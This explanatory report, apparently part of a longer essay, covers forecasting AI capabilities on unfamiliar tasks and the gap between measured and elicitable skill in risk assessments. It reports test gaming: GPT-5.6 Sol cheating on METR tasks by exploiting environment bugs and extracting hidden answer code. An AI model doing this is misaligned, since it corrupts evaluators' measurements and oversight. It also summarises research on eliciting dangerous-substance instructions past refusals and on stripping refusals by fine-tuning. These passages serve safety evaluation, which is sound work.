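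Scores on individual tests improve much less regularly than average prediction error. *Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale* (2024) contrasts the well-established laws for average prediction error with inconclusive results for particular capabilities. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores on only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as prediction error fell. On the rest, scores were noisy, showed no trend, fell, reversed direction or jumped.

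Even on the same set of common-sense questions, scores rose steadily in one group's experiments but reversed direction in another's, which used fewer answer choices and differed in other ways. Lourie and colleagues worked with small models and ordinary tests, and researchers with better methods may find more regularity. Still, their result means that a forecaster can't assume scores on a given task will follow a smooth curve just because overall progress is smooth.

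### When the gap grows instead

The gap between a model's skill and its score could also widen instead of closing. In the opening illustration, suppose the successor's skill doubles from 40% to 80%, but a plain prompt still brings out only one-eighth of it. The score would rise only from 5% to 10%, which would not look alarming, but the gap would grow from 35 points to 70.

A test can capture a larger share of a stronger model's skill and still understate that skill by more points. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol's official score was about a third of its score with better memory, a gap of 25 points. GPT-6 Astra's official score was nearly two-thirds of its score with better memory, but the gap was 36 points. The two models played different sets of games, so the comparison is rough.

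Some gaps between models' scores and their capabilities will probably widen. Someone has to discover the methods that suit a new model, and evaluators who learned that filler did nothing for GPT-3.5 had little reason to keep trying it on later models. A model may become better at a task than anyone who could demonstrate it or grade the results. Stronger agents can also make use of more time, so a test with a fixed time limit may stop them further below their best performance.

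On the other hand, stronger agents can find good methods by themselves, as they did with Brainfuck, so other gaps may shrink. We don't have measurements that track the same gap over several generations of models, using the same unfamiliar tasks and an equally thorough search for methods each time.

The two kinds of error are discovered at different times. If the gap closes, the successor's first test shows that the forecast was too low. If it widens, the test seems to confirm the forecast, and the error may go unnoticed until somebody outside the evaluation team finds a better way to use the model.

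## Methods for predicting a successor's performance on new tasks

To forecast a successor's performance on an untested task, we have to extrapolate both from today's models to the next one and from tasks with known scores to one without. Researchers have mostly checked their methods on one of these extrapolations at a time. The methods also use scores that depend on the prompt and harness, so any elicitation gap in those scores carries over into the forecast unless the method corrects for it.

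### Fine-tuning today's models

The Pythia models' scores were all at chance until Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned the models, after which the scores showed a trend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) use the same effect as a forecasting method in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*.

One method starts with several models that do no better than guessing on a task and fine-tunes each of them on different numbers of examples. The more examples are used, the weaker a model can be and still beat guessing. Fitting a curve to this relationship and extending it back to the handful of examples that would fit in a prompt gives an estimate of how strong a model has to be to do the task without fine-tuning.

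They measure a model's strength by its pretraining loss *L*, which is its average error in predicting text, so lower is better. The fitted relation is

score = *A* · max(*E*(*D*) − *L*, 0) + *B*, where *E*(*D*) = *k* · (log *D*)^*α* + *C*.

*D* is the number of training examples, and *B* is roughly the score from guessing. *E*(*D*) is the emergence point, the loss below which models fine-tuned on *D* examples start to beat guessing. *A* sets how fast scores rise as loss falls below that point. The researchers fit *k*, *α* and *C* to the data.

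Suppose the fit gives *k* = 0.05, *α* = 1 and *C* = 1.75, with natural logarithms. The emergence point is then a loss of 2.18 for 5,000 examples, 2.06 for 500, and 1.83 for five examples in a prompt. A model with a loss of 2.10 would show some skill after training on 5,000 examples but none after 500. The fit predicts that a successor will show some skill with only the five-example prompt once its loss falls below 1.83.

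Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, using versions saved at many points in training. They fitted the relation to the smallest model, whose versions all scored near chance, and compared the forecasts with what the two larger models did. On all four tests they tried, the predicted emergence point was within 0.1 units of loss of the true one. They then left out the strongest versions of the small model to see how early they could have made the forecast:

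| Test | Extra training compute the forecast could span |
|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times |

The figure for GSM8K is a little generous, because one forecast that used stronger versions just missed.

These distances are short. Snell and colleagues contrast them with an OpenAI forecast that spanned a factor of 1,000, for a capability that smaller models already showed to some degree. They also knew that larger models could pass their four tests. They tried a harder case, a set of programming problems called APPS, of which the three Llama 2 models solved between 0.04% and 0.16%. The fitted curve put the emergence point at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this forecast,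 which is for a larger Llama 2 trained on the same data, because Meta released no such model.

The method assumes that the successor is trained much like the models used in the fit. This is doubtful for frontier models, because their developers now do a lot of reinforcement learning after pretraining, which pretraining loss doesn't reflect. The method also predicts only when scores will rise above chance, and gives little information about how high they will go.

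The fine-tuning method has a great advantage for unfamiliar tasks: it can provide information even when every model tested scores zero before fine-tuning. It doesn't require deciding whether fine-tuning teaches a skill or reveals one, a question that Snell and colleagues leave open. But the smallest training sets that gave useful results often had a few hundred examples, and these small sets mattered most to the accuracy of the forecast. For many unfamiliar tasks, nobody could supply that many examples. Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may help less on tasks that combine many skills, such as those given to agents, and many dangerous tasks are of that type.

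### Predicting new scores from old ones

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a few underlying abilities may explain most of the differences between them. Ruan (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, fits such abilities to about 100 public models, without training any new ones. In its simplest form the fit has two steps:

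ability = *e* · log(training compute) + *c*

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*₁ · ability₁ + *w*₂ · ability₂ + … + *b*)))

Each family of models, such as Llama, has its own constants *e* and *c*, which describe how efficiently its developer turns compute into ability. Each benchmark has its own weights *w* and constant *b*. A forecaster estimates the successor's abilities from its compute, or from its scores on easy benchmarks, and uses them to predict its score on the harder benchmark.

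Ruan reports that several apparently sudden abilities follow this S-shaped curve and that small models are enough to predict them. GPT-4's performance as an agent also fitted a prediction from simpler, non-agentic tests, but GPT-4 already existed, and predicting an available score is an easier test of the method than predicting an unknown one. The method could also predict how much chain-of-thought prompting would help as models improved, so a forecaster can sometimes estimate the elicitation gap as well as the score if the elicitation method is already known.

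The research organisation Epoch AI uses an even simpler idea in its Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single number. In an index of this type, a model with capability *M* has an expected score of

1 / (1 + exp(−*s*(*M* − *d*)))

on a benchmark with difficulty *d* and slope *s*. The slope is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones.

If every model so far has scored close to zero, many combinations of difficulty and slope fit the data equally well. Here are two invented benchmarks on which today's best model, with a capability of 150, does almost equally badly:

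| Benchmark | Difficulty | Slope | Today's model (150) | Successor (165) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 0.1 | 0.7% | 3% |
| B | 167 | 0.3 | 0.6% | 35% |

A tester would need more than 100,000 attempts on each benchmark to distinguish today's model's two scores, and even then couldn't tell which row described the benchmark. The two forecasts for the successor differ by a factor of 12.

ARC-AGI-3 scores allow a rough check of extrapolation from earlier models. On the standard harness, the best score was 0.50% in March 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% about three months later. Extending a straight line through those two scores gives about 13% for early September, while an S-shaped curve gives about 41%. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. The S-shaped curve was much closer, but neither forecast was possible in March, when there was only one score. Neither accounts for the months developers had to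 train on similar games after the benchmark came out.

The larger problem is that unfamiliar tasks may depend on something the general abilities don't cover. For example, Sharma and colleagues' coding agents differed more on esoteric programming languages than a forecaster would have expected from their SWE-Bench Verified results alone.

Progress can differ between kinds of task for the same reason. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures that consist largely of programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and developers can reward correct ones. It found no speed-up on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine learning problems that gives models no external tools. Epoch AI notes that WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect.

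In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving, including some that the company hadn't released. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Extrapolating the earlier rate would have predicted only about half the improvement. But METR warned that the index, which consists of easily verified tasks, may overstate the real gain, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

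It is unclear what it means for AI capability to improve "twice as fast". *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as a thermometer does, so a small gain in a benchmark score can be a large gain in capability, or the reverse. If a point near the top of an index represents a smaller improvement than a point near the bottom, models could gain points twice as fast without improving twice as fast. This matters less when the forecast is a score on a particular task, because we can check it against the actual score. But a forecaster who extends a trend over time still has to choose a scale, because a trend that is straight on one scale can be curved on another.

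### Matching a task's demands to a model's abilities

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes a method that, unlike the previous one, can predict performance on a task no model has tried. It rates what the task demands using 18 rubrics, which cover abilities such as logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of these rubrics and has GPT-4o rate every test question from 0 to 5 on each, according to how much that ability contributes to solving the question.

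The same scales describe the models. If a model usually succeeds on questions that demand logical reasoning at level 3 and usually fails at level 5, its level is between the two. The forecaster rates the new task's demands, compares them with the model's levels and estimates the chance of success.

Suppose the new task is to diagnose a fault in the old pump controller from its manual. For illustration, say that a model with ability *a* meets a demand *d* with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2(*a* − *d*))), and that it has to meet all the demands independently:

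| Ability | Task's demand | Today's model | Chance | Successor | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 3 | 4.5 | 95% | 5.0 | 98% |
| Identifying relevant information | 4 | 4.0 | 50% | 4.5 | 73% |
| Knowledge of applied science | 4 | 3.0 | 12% | 4.0 | 50% |
| Verbal comprehension | 3 | 5.0 | 98% | 5.0 | 98% |
| Whole task | | | 6% | | 35% |

The successor is at most one level better on any scale, but its chance of success is about six times as high. The evaluator can also use the table to decide what to try first on today's model. If a better reference library raised that model's chance of having the necessary technical knowledge from 12% to 50%, its chance of succeeding at the whole task would rise from 6% to 23%.

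The rule in this example is much simpler than the real method, which trains a separate program, called an assessor, to predict from the demand ratings whether a model will answer a question correctly. The paper reports that its assessor predicted results well on new questions, including those from tasks and benchmarks it was not trained on. Average benchmark scores have had limited success at predicting results on individual questions.

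The researchers used the assessor on models whose abilities they had already measured. A successor's ability profile has to be forecast first, so the right-hand columns of the table are guesses until the model exists.

Ratings of this kind also miss the form of unfamiliarity that shift ciphers revealed. Decoding a sentence takes the same reasoning at a shift of 2 as at a shift of 3, so a sensible rater would rate the two tasks the same, even though GPT-4 could usually decode a shift of 3 but hardly ever a shift of 2. To capture the difference, the scales would have to include how much practice a model has had with a task, perhaps estimated from public text as McCoy and colleagues did. An assessor tested on new benchmarks can still do well without such a scale if those benchmarks are about as familiar to the models as the old ones.

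Poor elicitation can also distort the profile. If a model scores badly on spatial reasoning because the test uses an awkward format, its profile will list a low level for that ability, and the assessor will underestimate the model on every task that requires it. The rater also has to guess what a task involves if nobody has done it before.

### Extrapolating time horizons

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it is expected to succeed half the time. METR chose this measure because agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single action. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) reports that human completion time strongly predicted which tasks the models of the time could do.

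METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It tries out harnesses on a small set of practice tasks, then runs the model six times on each task in the main set. Finally, it fits a logistic curve, which we can write as

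P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do a task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *β* is how sharply the model's probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that probability is one half.

A model's success rate often falls slowly as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. These figures imply a slope *β* of about 0.58. On that curve, the model would succeed at 71% of tasks that take a person one hour and 28% of those that take 24 hours.

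How long a task takes people is only part of what makes it hard. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A forecaster can't predict from a model's time horizon alone which group a new task will fall into. An unfamiliar task seems more likely to be one the model fails.

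To forecast a successor, the forecaster plots the horizons of past models against their release dates and extends the line. Growth has been roughly exponential, but the rate depends on the period and on the tasks. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because the new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones. Take Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes on the new suite and extend it by a year:

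| Trend used | Doubling time | Forecast a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 93 hours |

The first result came within about ten weeks, when METR put Opus 4.6 at 12 hours. The fastest of these trends would have given about nine. But Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the result is compatible with all three trends. Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence for an upper limit. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. Since May 2026, it has marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

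The measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was even less certain. Sol's estimated time horizon ranged from about 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids as cheating. Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had run on its standard harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

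The range is this wide partly because the curve is shallow. If Sol's curve were as shallow as Opus 4.5's, a model with an 11-hour horizon would succeed at 45% of 16-hour tasks, and one with a 270-hour horizon would succeed at 84%. So reclassifying some of the runs on a few dozen long tasks can multiply the estimated horizon by 25.

Estimates of Sol's skill are probably wrong whether they count all cheating runs as successes or all as failures. The first method credits Sol with tasks it didn't do, and the second assumes it couldn't have done them honestly, which the runs don't show. METR could learn more by closing the loophole and running the same task again. METR thinks that prompts and the harness affect how often models cheat, so part of the uncertainty comes from how the model was elicited.

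METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, tried to address the shortage of hard tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and others that are more open-ended. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, had predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of developers' spending on compute. The update shows no such slowdown yet, at least on tasks that software can check.

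Models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. In one of the new tasks, they rated philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR had used a similar task in September, when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 on a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. In another of the new tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. Press accounts differ on how broadly the staff dismissed the evaluations, so it is safer to conclude only that the models did poorly.

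Even if a model clearly failed, we wouldn't know how much of the failure was due to poor elicitation. METR's researchers judge whether an evaluation is useful, and a model may need several examples with their comments to work out what they consider useful, much as Llama needed to know that the better poem was the one that mentioned the sun. Comparing a plain request with one that included past designs and the researchers' opinions of them would help show how much elicitation matters. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Newsroom America, welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised that the models fell short.

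Critics had long been asking for less artificial tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's original tasks have automatic scoring, rarely punish mistakes and never involve other agents, and that the human times come from a small and biased sample of people. METR acknowledges most of the differences from real work, and adds that its times are probably too long because the people it hires know less about a project than someone who works on it every day. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam claims that horizon estimates based on a capability index are 33 to 41 times the figures that AI companies report from their own research work. That comparison is between different kinds of task, so it shows how badly a forecaster can go wrong by applying a horizon from clean software tasks to something else. The benchmark trend could still be right for the tasks it measures.

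METR found exponential growth in time horizons in several fields besides software, but at very different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. For a task far from software, a forecaster needs at least a few results from that field to know where the trend starts. If every model so far has failed, there is no trend to extend. The time a person needs may also be the wrong measure of a task's difficulty for a model. With only a prompt, GPT-5.4 could not write a Brainfuck program that takes a person an hour, but it can immediately write a Python program that might take the same person just as long.

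### Asking experts

Experts can combine all of these methods with information that no formula includes, such as what developers plan to train their models on. This is valuable for unfamiliar tasks, because a task that is unfamiliar to one model may be familiar to its successor. However, it is hard to know how accurate experts' forecasts are, and in fast-moving areas they have been both too high and too low.

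The best-known forecast that proved too high comes from AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which AI systems soon speed up their own development. Commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, compared it with GPT-5's results that August. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-Bench Verified would rise from about 64% when it was published to 85% by the end of August. The score reached about 75%, roughly half the predicted gain. By one commenter's reading of the scenario's graph, the 80% time horizon would be four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes and that of Opus 4.5, late that year, was 27 minutes, so the forecast was about nine times too high.

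Forecasts for 2026 have tended to be too low. A METR staff member predicted that at the end of 2026 agents would still fail about half the time on tasks that take people 24 hours, but withdrew the forecast two months into the year in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. One dataset had 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours. By February, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Agents had also built programs that would take people weeks or months, such as a web browser and a compiler. The author thought these successes went beyond what a naive reading of the measured time horizons would suggest.

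The speed-up at Anthropic also surprised people who follow the subject closely. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR, whose team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either, estimated a factor of about 2, with a range of 1.3 to 3. Greenblatt's forecast may have missed by less than it seems, because the top of his range meets the bottom of METR's.

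A forecast can also go from too high to too low. AI 2027 was well ahead of events in the summer of 2025, but thezvi judges that by November 2026 the acceleration METR had found was several months ahead of the scenario. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as writing that the intelligence explosion seemed likely to happen in 2027 "after all". Because the direction of the error reversed in little more than a year, we could have learned little from a single check about whether the scenario was sound.

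Averaging several experts' forecasts reduces error only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Mother Jones describes the people most worried about extreme AI risks as a small world whose premises others strongly dispute. Many of them also draw on the same few measurements, especially METR's. If a benchmark they share overstates or understates progress on all the tasks that matter, their average forecast will too. The redactions in METR's report make this worse, because most experts have to rely on its conclusions without seeing the main evidence.

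These misses all concern software, benchmarks or the pace of research, where experts had years of results to work from. We can learn little from them about how well anyone can predict success at an unfamiliar task, which may have no earlier results. Evaluators could build up a record by asking experts for probabilities on particular unfamiliar tasks before each new model comes out. For each task, they would need to ask both whether the model will pass with a plain prompt and whether it will pass after a stated amount of work on tools, attempts and fine-tuning. An expert who foresees the growth in skill but wrongly expects the old elicitation gap to persist would do well on the second question and badly on the first.

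## What low scores on unfamiliar tasks can show in a risk assessment

Suppose a few waterworks still run on the obsolete pump controller, and a developer has to decide whether to release a model that might help someone sabotage them. The evaluators can't attack a real waterworks, so they build a simulated one. The model tries 50 times to take control of it and fails every time. The developer would like to conclude that the model is safe to release as far as waterworks are concerned.

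### From a failed test to a claim of safety

That conclusion rests on five inferences:

1. The model failed 50 times, so under the test's conditions it succeeds rarely or never.
2. It would also fail for attackers, who may have a better harness, a bigger budget or a fine-tuned copy.
3. If it can't take over the simulated waterworks, it can't take over a real one.
4. If it can't do the whole job alone, it won't be much help to a person who wants to do it.
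5. All this will stay true until somebody tests the model again.

A low score can understate the risk. Fifty attempts may be too few, and attackers may get more out of the model than the evaluators did. Real plants have people defending them, but the simulation may still be harder for the model because a real plant also has published manuals and careless employees. A model that completes seven of eight stages is a great help to someone who can complete the eighth. A better harness may also come out a month after the model's release.

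Small doubts about each inference add up. If each of five inferences has a 90% chance of holding, given the ones before it, there is only a 59% chance that they all hold. A single genuine success would need much less argument, because it would prove that the model can do the proxy task under at least one procedure.

### What a run of failures rules out

Arithmetic can settle only how often the model succeeds under the test's own conditions. A model with a true success rate of 5.8% would fail 50 independent attempts in a row only 5% of the time, so the evaluators can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 6%. The next table shows what an attacker could do with 20 attempts if the true rate were right at that limit:

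| Failures in a row | 95% upper limit on success rate | Attacker's chance of a success in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 99.8% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 70% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6% |

To be 95% confident that an attacker has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, evaluators need about 58 failed attempts for every attempt the attacker can make. If the attacker can afford 1,000 attempts, evaluators need about 58,000 failures, which cost $290,000 at $5 each.

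How many attempts an attacker gets depends on the task. Someone who breaks into a live waterworks may alert the staff with the first mistake, but someone who develops an attack program on their own copy of the controller can fail repeatedly without anyone noticing.

GPT-5.4 failed all 80 Whitespace problems, which puts an upper limit of 3.7% on its success rate. That limit applies only to the prompt the researchers used, and the model solved all 80 problems when it had tools.

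### Forecasting rare successes

An average success rate can also understate the risk, because an attacker may try many ways of asking and keep whichever works best. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use a much smaller sample to estimate how well the best of a very large number of queries would work.

For each query, they measure the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's output shows the behaviour they are looking for. This can be far too small to show up in a few samples, but researchers can calculate it from the probabilities that the model gives to a particular harmful answer. Let *q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches. Drawing on extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs, Jones and colleagues expect that for large *n*

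−ln *q*(*n*) ≈ *c* · *n*^(−*k*),

with constants *c* and *k* that they fit to the ten highest values in the test set. In an invented example, −ln *q* is 12 for 100 queries and 9 for 1,000. Each tenfold increase in queries then multiplies it by 0.75:

| Queries | −ln *q* | Elicitation probability of the best query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 1 in 160,000 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 1 in 8,100 |
| 10,000 | 6.75 | 1 in 850 |
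| 100,000 | 5.06 | 1 in 160 |

An evaluator who sampled each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see none of them work. But the forecast is that someone with 100,000 queries will find one that works about once in 160 tries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using two Claude models from 2024 and their base models. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the sampled queries. But their average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by a factor of a thousand or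 more.

The method suits a model that has some information but usually refuses to give it. It is harder to apply when it is unclear whether the model has a skill. The researchers knew the harmful answer in advance and could look up its probability, but nobody can do that for an attack that no one has invented. The test queries also have to resemble those that people will later use, and the attackers in the experiment did not change their approach after failing. The forecast covers more queries to the same model, so it does not carry over to a successor, which would have its own constants.

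### Safety margins and repeat tests

Since evaluators can't close the elicitation gap completely, developers can allow for it with a safety margin, which is the difference between the score at which they act and the score at which they think a model would be dangerous. Suppose a model would be dangerous if it took over the simulated waterworks half the time. If attackers might add 20 percentage points with better elicitation, and new harnesses might add 10 more before the next test, the developer should act at 20%.

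On unfamiliar tasks, allowances for abilities that a test failed to elicit are guesses. Tools revealed a gap of at least 96 points between GPT-5.4's score in Brainfuck and what it could do, while similar tools raised Kimi K2.5's score by only 5 points. A margin wide enough to cover GPT-5.4's gap would also have stopped Kimi and every other model that took the test.

Evaluators can also build in a margin by making the task clearly easier, for example by giving the model the waterworks' passwords. A model that can take over the plant without the passwords should also manage it with them, so the easier test should give an earlier warning. Failure with the passwords is also stronger evidence of inability than failure without them. But the passwords only help with getting in, so the model would still fail both versions if the harness deleted the manual halfway through.

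A margin also shrinks as people learn to use the model better. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by changing two settings, without changing the model. It would therefore make sense for evaluators to keep the tasks a model failed and rerun them whenever a new method helps a comparable model. A developer that hosts the model can then add protections or withdraw it. If people have already downloaded the parameters, evaluators can only use the new results to warn everyone else.

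### What the frameworks require

The large developers have published frameworks that commit them to testing their models and taking precautions if a model crosses a threshold. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a model as High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. A model is Critical if, with tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. The framework requires safeguards before release for High models and during development for Critical ones. The Critical level in biology also includes helping an expert create a new threat. The highest thresholds therefore depend largely on tasks that nobody has demonstrated, for which capabilities are hardest to elicit.

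OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in use. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes this line and objects that the point of such tests is to get an upper bound. The objection is fair, because a safety claim needs to establish that a model is no more capable than its score indicates, and a test can prove only that it is at least that capable. Where sandbagging is the concern, the framework provides for a conservative upper bound in place of the score, but a model can also score too low without sandbagging.

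Another rule could leave out some unfamiliar tasks altogether. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if it can build evaluations whose results closely match the potential for harm. Capabilities that don't meet its criteria, such as help with nuclear weapons, go on a list for further research, where its commitments are looser. A risk can therefore get less attention because it is hard to test.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows how a developer can act on an inconclusive result. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August the company announced it "cannot rule out" the Critical level and paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, after more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model did meet the Critical threshold. Between the two announcements, the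 company began to rewrite the framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first policy defined capability levels with matching precautions, and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put those precautions in place in time. The October 2024 version had evaluators assume that attackers might steal the model or get around its refusals, and consider what harnesses, fine-tuning and expert prompting could add. It also called for new tests once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had built up. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July is organised around a safety roadmap and Risk Reports, with rules for external review. Outside reviewers could catch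 weak elicitation if they can see the harness and the transcripts as well as the scores.

In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind built a safety margin into the timing of its tests. It planned early warning evaluations that a model should pass before it becomes dangerous, and aimed to repeat them after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The warning therefore has to come at least a sixfold increase in effective compute before the model becomes dangerous. Snell and colleagues' fine-tuning method isn't enough for this, because they could use it to predict capabilities only across increases of about two to four times.

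The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI addresses the elicitation gap most directly. Companies that sign it agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what the relevant attackers could do, and to leave a safety margin for under-elicitation and later improvements. METR's (2025) template for a company framework, an older version of which followed a draft of the Code, sets separate standards for the evaluators' qualifications, their resources, the choice of tests and the rigour of the testing. Even a company that meets all of these standards can't prove that no better elicitation procedure exists.

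### Three attempts to put a ceiling on risk

Evaluators have tried to get closer to an upper bound by acting as the attacker, by fixing the attacker's budget, and by measuring how much a model helps real people.

In 2025, before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose parameters anyone can download, OpenAI modified it as an attacker might. It removed the model's refusals and used reinforcement learning to train it on biology tasks, with web browsing, and on hacking contests. The resulting models did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged below its High level. gpt-oss may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models.

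Testing gpt-oss after this training gives much better evidence than a plain prompt would have, because a real attacker could do the same training. But the result only sets an upper limit on gpt-oss's capabilities relative to o3's. If OpenAI had underestimated o3 on some unfamiliar task, the comparison would lead it to underestimate gpt-oss too. The result also covers only the training methods of 2025, and people can keep their copies of the model indefinitely and train them with later methods.

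The UK's AI Security Institute limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task when estimating the length of cyber task they could complete 80% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Even under that limit, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on nearly all of the longest tasks in the narrower test suite. Without the limit, the success rates would have been too high for the institute to calculate a reliable figure.

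A token limit makes it clear that a low score applies only to attackers who spend no more than the limit, but this limit is low. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, it comes to $25 per task. The median researcher at OpenAI used about $2,400 worth of agents per day in October 2026, so a serious attacker could spend far more than $25.

The institute also sharply revised its estimate of the trend. In November 2025, it estimated that the task length doubled every eight months, or grew 2.8 times in a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or 5.9 times in a year, and the two newest models then exceeded that trend too. A one-year safety margin based on the November estimate would have been about half as large as the February estimate required.

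In longer simulated attacks, Mythos Preview completed a 32-step break-in to a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed an attack on an industrial control system, which no model had managed before, in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, evaluators can miss a developing skill. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would fail all ten 35% of the time.

In a randomised trial run in the summer of 2025 and published in February 2026, the research group Active Site measured how much language models help people. In the trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks resembling the steps of producing a virus. Of these, 77 had access to language models and the internet, and 76 had only the internet. Four participants with models completed the core tasks, compared with five without.

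The trial directly measures whether models help people, which is hard to infer from how models perform alone, and it tests hands-on work instead of knowledge. But success was so rare in both groups that the trial could have missed a substantial effect. A rough 95% interval for the models' effect on the success rate runs from a drop of 9 percentage points to a rise of 6, which would nearly double the rate. The group with models also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though chance could explain that. The novices did their own prompting, and later models may help more. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not have a very large effect for novices like these.

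### When tests overstate what models can do

Benchmarks suggested that the models of 2025 knew a great deal about biology, but using the models didn't make novices much more successful in the laboratory. Models can also look better at AI research in tests than they are in practice.

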